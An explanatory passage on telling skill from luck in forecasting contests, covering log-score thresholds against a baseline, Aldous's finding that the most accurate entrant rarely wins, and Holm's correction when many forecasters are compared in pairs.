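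People are much less likely to come out ahead by luck when misses are counted too. If each of the 100 people says 60% on 20 such questions, a person needs at least six successes to outscore a baseline that correctly says 5% each time. The chance that at least one of them gets six or more is about 3%.

The log score gives a simple rule for limiting flukes among any number of forecasters. If the baseline's probabilities are right, someone who bets at its odds will on average end with the money they started with. Their chance of multiplying it by 2,048, which corresponds to a total relative score of 11 bits, is therefore at most 1 in 2,048. Among 100 forecasters, the chance that anyone reaches 11 bits by luck is at most 4.9%, even if some copy each other. A person who says 60% against a baseline of 5% on three questions, and is right all three times, scores 10.8 bits, just short of 11. But reaching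 11 bits shows only that the baseline was wrong. If the baseline is out of date, anyone who has read the latest papers could reach it.

The best forecaster in a contest may have little chance of winning. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate few never won. The top few made nearly identical forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants made more varied errors, and a few of them happened to err toward the actual outcomes.

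When even the best contestants had errors of 15 points, the more accurate ones did win more often. Forecasts of side effects are probably closer to this case for now. Aldous also assumed that contestants make independent errors. People who read the same dataset often make the same mistake, so the paradox may be weaker in practice. But MacKay, who won a football prediction contest at his university by 0.002, concludes that he was probably lucky.

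Forecasters whose bold predictions come true may even be worse than average overall, as Denrell and Fang found in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, they also derive this conclusion from a formal model and support it with two laboratory experiments.

A judge who compares every pair of forecasters also needs a stricter test. Twenty forecasters make 190 pairs, so if all were equally good, a 5% risk per pair would produce an average of 9.5 false differences. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's correction. The judge sorts the pairs from the strongest evidence to the weakest. The first pair must pass at a risk of 0.05/190, the second at 0.05/189, and so on until one fails. Comparing each forecaster only with the baseline takes 20 tests, so the correction is much milder.

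The most convincing way to check whether a forecaster was lucky is to test them on a new set of unrelated questions, just as a second training run shows which results were false alarms.
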